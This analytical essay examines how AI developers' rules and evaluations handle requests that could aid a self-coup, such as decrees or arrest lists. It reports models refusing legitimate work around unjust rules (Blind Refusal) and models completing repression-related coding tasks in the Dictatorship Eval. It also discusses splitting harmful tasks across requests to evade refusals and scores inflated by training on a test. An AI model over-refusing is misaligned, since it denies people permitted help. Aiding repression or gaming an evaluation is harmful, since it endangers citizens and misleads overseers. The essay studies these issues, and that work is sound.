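Askell and colleagues illustrate counterfactual impact with freely available information, which would include the public directory of legislators. But a model could reason that its help makes no difference because another company's model would draft the decree anyway. As with the twenty willing lawyers in one building, counterfactual impact should measure what the work adds, no matter who else might do it.

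The proximate cause consideration is too coarse to rank the three running examples. Askell and colleagues compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and judge the first more culpable. Drafting the decree, compiling the list and formatting the release are all more like teaching the class, because other people decide what to do with the result. The consideration would matter more if Claude were working as an agent, a system that can take actions by itself, and sent the list straight to the police.

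No item on the list of considerations corresponds directly to the helper's role in planning. The constitution covers part of that role by holding Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. That standard would apply if Claude volunteered a clause that kept the courts out, as Lehmann did. A request for "a decree that will hold up" is harder to classify, because the user has asked for the result but left the clauses to Claude.

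A model's ordinary helpfulness can also increase its contribution to the plot. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's final goals and to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about. Lepora and Goodin would call this responsiveness. A model with this habit would probably point out that the announcement and the decree set different curfews. The habit is useful in most work, but here it would make the model more useful to the plotters than a press officer who only formats the documents.

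The list of considerations also omits shared purpose, but this omission matters less because shared purpose is a poor guide to which tasks to refuse.

The constitution assigns no numbers to these considerations. Claude has to weigh them against the benefits of helping, and Askell and colleagues write that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. Claude can imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. In the earlier example of a list with home addresses, about 48 of the 1,000 would be plotters. Giving everyone the officials' office contacts instead would help most of the honest senders and be of little use to the plotters.

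The constitution also mentions that this way of thinking can help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It helps most if Claude imagines 1,000 people sending the whole series of requests instead of only the latest one. Many people might ask for two officials' addresses, but few honest people would ask for the entire opposition's addresses, two at a time. If the pieces are in separate conversations, or go to different companies' models, no model receives the whole series, and only a developer that monitors use across accounts might notice the part sent to its own models.

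Claude usually can't verify who is asking, and Askell and colleagues warn that people sometimes invent credentials to get harmful help. In a self-coup, the person asking may really be, for example, the president's chief of staff, which makes the request more dangerous. The constitution lists both legitimate authority and political freedom among the values Claude should weigh. A decree closing the legislature brings the two into conflict, though the authority behind it may only appear legitimate.

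The constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that this excludes the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the US military, even though the constitution itself compares Claude to a soldier. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, insisting on limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Neither limit would clearly cover drafting a decree. A president planning a self-coup is also more likely than other plotters to have a government version of a model.

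The text dates from January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* web page had an almost identical opening in late November, including the restriction to general-access models.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. Those principles, as set out in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), state that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes".

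These principles do not mention coups, but a list of opposition members to arrest would serve persecution, and closing an elected legislature surely erodes civic participation. They also set no minimum size for the help, and even formatting an announcement can slightly facilitate persecution. The British and American statutes on accomplices also don't distinguish between large and small help. That omission does less harm in the principles than in the statutes, because refusing to format a document is much less serious than convicting the person who formatted it.

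For other requests, the Model Spec relies heavily on a chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules, called root-level rules, come first, followed by its adjustable system rules, instructions from the developer who built the application, and instructions from the user. Mowshowitz found this order fundamentally unchanged. It determines whose instructions prevail but doesn't measure how much a plan depends on the task. Suppose the president's office builds a drafting tool for the ministries and instructs it to leave expiry dates out of decrees. If a ministry lawyer asks for a thirty-day limit, the office's instruction outranks the lawyer's, unless a root-level rule applies.

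According to Mowshowitz, the revised Spec's account of what root-level rules are for puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of applicable law. The emphasis on privacy could stop a model from supplying officials' home addresses, but the emphasis on law is less useful in a self-coup, because a decree can change what the law allows. On 1 March 1933, for example, a German police officer could detain a Communist without charge and cite the previous day's decree.

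The revision also gives models more room for judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the five values, minimising harm, as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Those consequences could include both how much depends on the decree and who could still reject it. But the phrase "foreseeable consequences" doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't help a model when the decree scores higher on one and the list scores higher on the other.

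Mowshowitz also reports a new note that models should not get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly. A model that may not compile an arrest list should not have another agent compile it. The note rules out one way of splitting a task, but it concerns the model's own conduct, whereas the constitution's remark concerns users who split tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both combine fixed limits with judgment, though Mowshowitz thinks their approaches have grown further apart, with Anthropic emphasising character and OpenAI emphasising principles of action. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents wide access to AI as better than control by a few. Wide access would give a coup's opponents useful tools, but it would not bring back the officials whose refusals used to slow a coup down.

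### The Dictatorship Eval

Rules describe what developers want, but a model may behave differently. In March 2026, Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a surveillance system or targeting a company's critics. The requests had six levels of difficulty, ranging from those that stated their aim openly to ordinary coding jobs where only the surrounding codebase revealed what the system was for. Other AI models scored the responses from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as resistance.

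Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. Claude and ChatGPT also resisted every request that developed over several turns, while DeepSeek complied with all of those. At the hardest level, every model complied with nearly every request.

Hall stresses that the codebases' purpose was barely disguised. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database and added rate limiting to a system that flagged criticism of government officials. Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to people it identified as a company's critics. In one case Claude raised a significant concern but made the change anyway. In a rare refusal, it would not improve code for identifying political dissidents and targeting them for disruption.

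These edits would receive quite different grades. If the bug stopped the database from working, fixing it could be central to the repression. Adding logging might be closer to formatting a press release, since the system would run without it. Both edits are fairly close to the harm if the system is already in use. The models should still have declined both under the earlier table of responses, because the purpose was plain.

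The result does not show why they complied. They may have failed to notice the plan because they didn't examine the codebase. Or they may have understood the codebase and treated a small edit as harmless, which would be a failure to grade the task or to act on the grade. The hardest level changes both where the aim appears and what kind of work is requested, so its results can't separate these explanations.

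Hall later wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic was using the test to train and evaluate Claude under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". He wrote that the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report released with the model, showed continued improvement, and that another model, Mythos, appeared to do better still. Opus 4.6 already resisted every direct request, so any gain over it must come from the harder levels, unless Anthropic changed the scenarios or the scoring.

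When a model has been trained on a test, a better score on that test is weaker evidence than improvement on unfamiliar requests. The model may learn to recognise a surveillance database without learning to check what an arrest list is for. Hall therefore wants new scenarios that developers cannot train on, and also wants OpenAI, Google and others to use the test.

### PowerBench

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of requests, many of them unrelated to dictatorship. It tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. In some requests, the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone. In others, the user wanted someone else to lose power, or wanted to take that power for themselves. The control requests would not shift anyone's power but might be refused for other reasons.

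| Request | Average refusal rate |
| --- | --- |
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

Excluding control requests, all 24 models refused requests for power grabs most often and requests for self-advancement least often. For power grabs, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. Control requests showed no such trend, so the models probably refused more often because of who would lose power, rather than because the requests involved large groups.

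This resembles the effect of badness in Lepora and Goodin's formula, since taking power from a society is usually worse than taking it from one person. It provides no evidence about centrality, because the requests are for help towards a goal, with no means specified. Martorell and colleagues left the means out deliberately so that they couldn't be the reason a model refused. PowerBench includes requests for help taking control of a legislature, but none for a particular clause of a decree or a list of names.

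The 41.3% also doesn't mean that models were wrong to help with the other 58.7%. A challenger who wants to win an election also wants to take power from someone, and a model may respond with campaign advice. PowerBench also counts partial help as help. A response that gives officials' office contacts but withholds their home addresses would therefore count the same as one that gives both, even though the home addresses could determine whether the police find the officials.

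Some findings concern who makes the request. The planner of a self-coup is already powerful, but the user's existing power had no detectable effect on refusals within any single type of request, and only a modest effect when Martorell and colleagues pooled all the power-shifting requests. Models were also more reluctant to help users who described themselves as AI agents, and the odds of refusal for power grabs were about twice as high for these users. If AI systems began delegating parts of a plan to one another, this reluctance would help preserve the check that human officials provide.

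Martorell and colleagues also varied the nationalities of the user and the target. Models from both American and Chinese developers were somewhat less willing to help Americans take power from others than to help others take power from Americans. When the test set American and Chinese sides against each other, swapping the sides changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Even a small difference is hard to justify by how much the task contributes to the plan, because an arrest list is equally useful to a plotter of any nationality.

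These results come from single messages to models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Models that reason first or see a whole project might respond differently.

### Testing for a task's place in a plan

Hall varied how openly the request revealed its aim, and Martorell and colleagues varied the goal and the people involved. A test of whether a model responds to centrality and proximity would have to keep the goal and the task the same and change only the rest of the plan.

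Suppose an aide in an invented country asks a model to compile details of forty officials and attaches a folder of memos. The folder has four versions. In two of them, the police have no useful files on the officials, and the list's centrality is 0.5 by the earlier method. In the other two, the police have an 80% chance of managing with their own files, which lowers the centrality to 0.1. Within each pair, one version has one doubtful decision remaining before anyone uses the list, and the other has five. If each decision has a 0.8 chance of going the planners' way, the list's proximity is 0.8 with one decision remaining and about 0.33 with five.

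The table shows made-up results for how often a model declines.

| | One decision remains | Five decisions remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police need the list | 60% | 40% |
| Police can probably manage without it | 50% | 30% |

On these figures, the refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points when the arrests depend more on the list (centrality) and by 20 when the list is closer to the arrests (proximity). A developer trying to stop seizures of power would probably want centrality to matter more, because refusing to provide a list the police can do without achieves little.

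The memos should leave some doubt about whether there is a plot. If they openly describe a coup, the model should decline all four versions, and the test wouldn't show whether it takes centrality and proximity into account. The memos also have to suggest a plot equally strongly in every version. This is difficult when varying proximity, because a memo reporting that the police are ready to move makes a plot seem more likely as well as closer. Before running the test, researchers could ask people to estimate the chance of a plot in each version and discard any scenario in which the estimates differ much.

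Each scenario also needs a legitimate counterpart, such as helping with the guest list for a state ceremony, in one version where the organisers could replace the list and one where they couldn't. If a model declines to help more often when the ceremony depends on the list, it has learned to treat important work in general as suspect, which would be a serious fault in an assistant.

With 200 scenarios in four versions each, a model would give 800 responses, 400 on each side of either comparison. If it declined about half of them and the responses were independent, a difference of 10 percentage points would be nearly three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Responses to versions of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the analysis would have to allow for that, as Martorell and colleagues did for repeated prompts. The scoring should also record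 when a model asks a question or leaves something out, since these are often better responses than refusing.

A second part of the test could show the model an entire invented plan with ten tasks and ask which task it would be most important to withhold. Researchers could compare the answer with centrality scores calculated from the same plan. If the model chose formatting the release, it would need to get better at grading. If it correctly chose the decree but had drafted one in the first part when it should have asked or declined, better grading alone would not solve the problem.

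### Whether models should judge every task

Even a model that grades tasks well might not be the right judge of them, and Hall sets out the case against making it one. The same request to simplify a content moderation process could serve ordinary administration or repression, depending on facts the model can't see. A model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for most legitimate institutional work. Elections and courts already govern what officials may do, the argument goes, and private companies should not take over that role by deciding which of an elected government's requests are acceptable. In the dispute over military use of Claude, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, similarly accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

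This argument is strong for ordinary government work. It is weaker in a self-coup, because the elected president uses the office to remove the legislature and courts that are supposed to restrain it. A ministry lawyer who refuses to draft the decree doesn't take over the government, and the president can still ask someone else. But a widely used model has more influence than any lawyer, because its refusal can affect every ministry at once, so its developer has a stronger reason to keep refusals narrow and to publish the rules behind them.

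Hall partly agrees with both sides. He thinks models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that democratic, regulatory and contractual rules should determine how they respond. The second part of the proposed test would measure that ability to recognise, without requiring a refusal. In his later post, he adds that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get round a model's safeguards, so limits on such people must also exist outside the model.

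Training models to refuse more often can also help the people seizing power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models usually decline to help people get around a rule, even when it is unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, and often after acknowledging the case against the rule. A decree issued during a coup is one of those rules. South Korean legislators had to get past the police to vote against martial law, and a model that treated the blockade like any other rule would have refused to help them.
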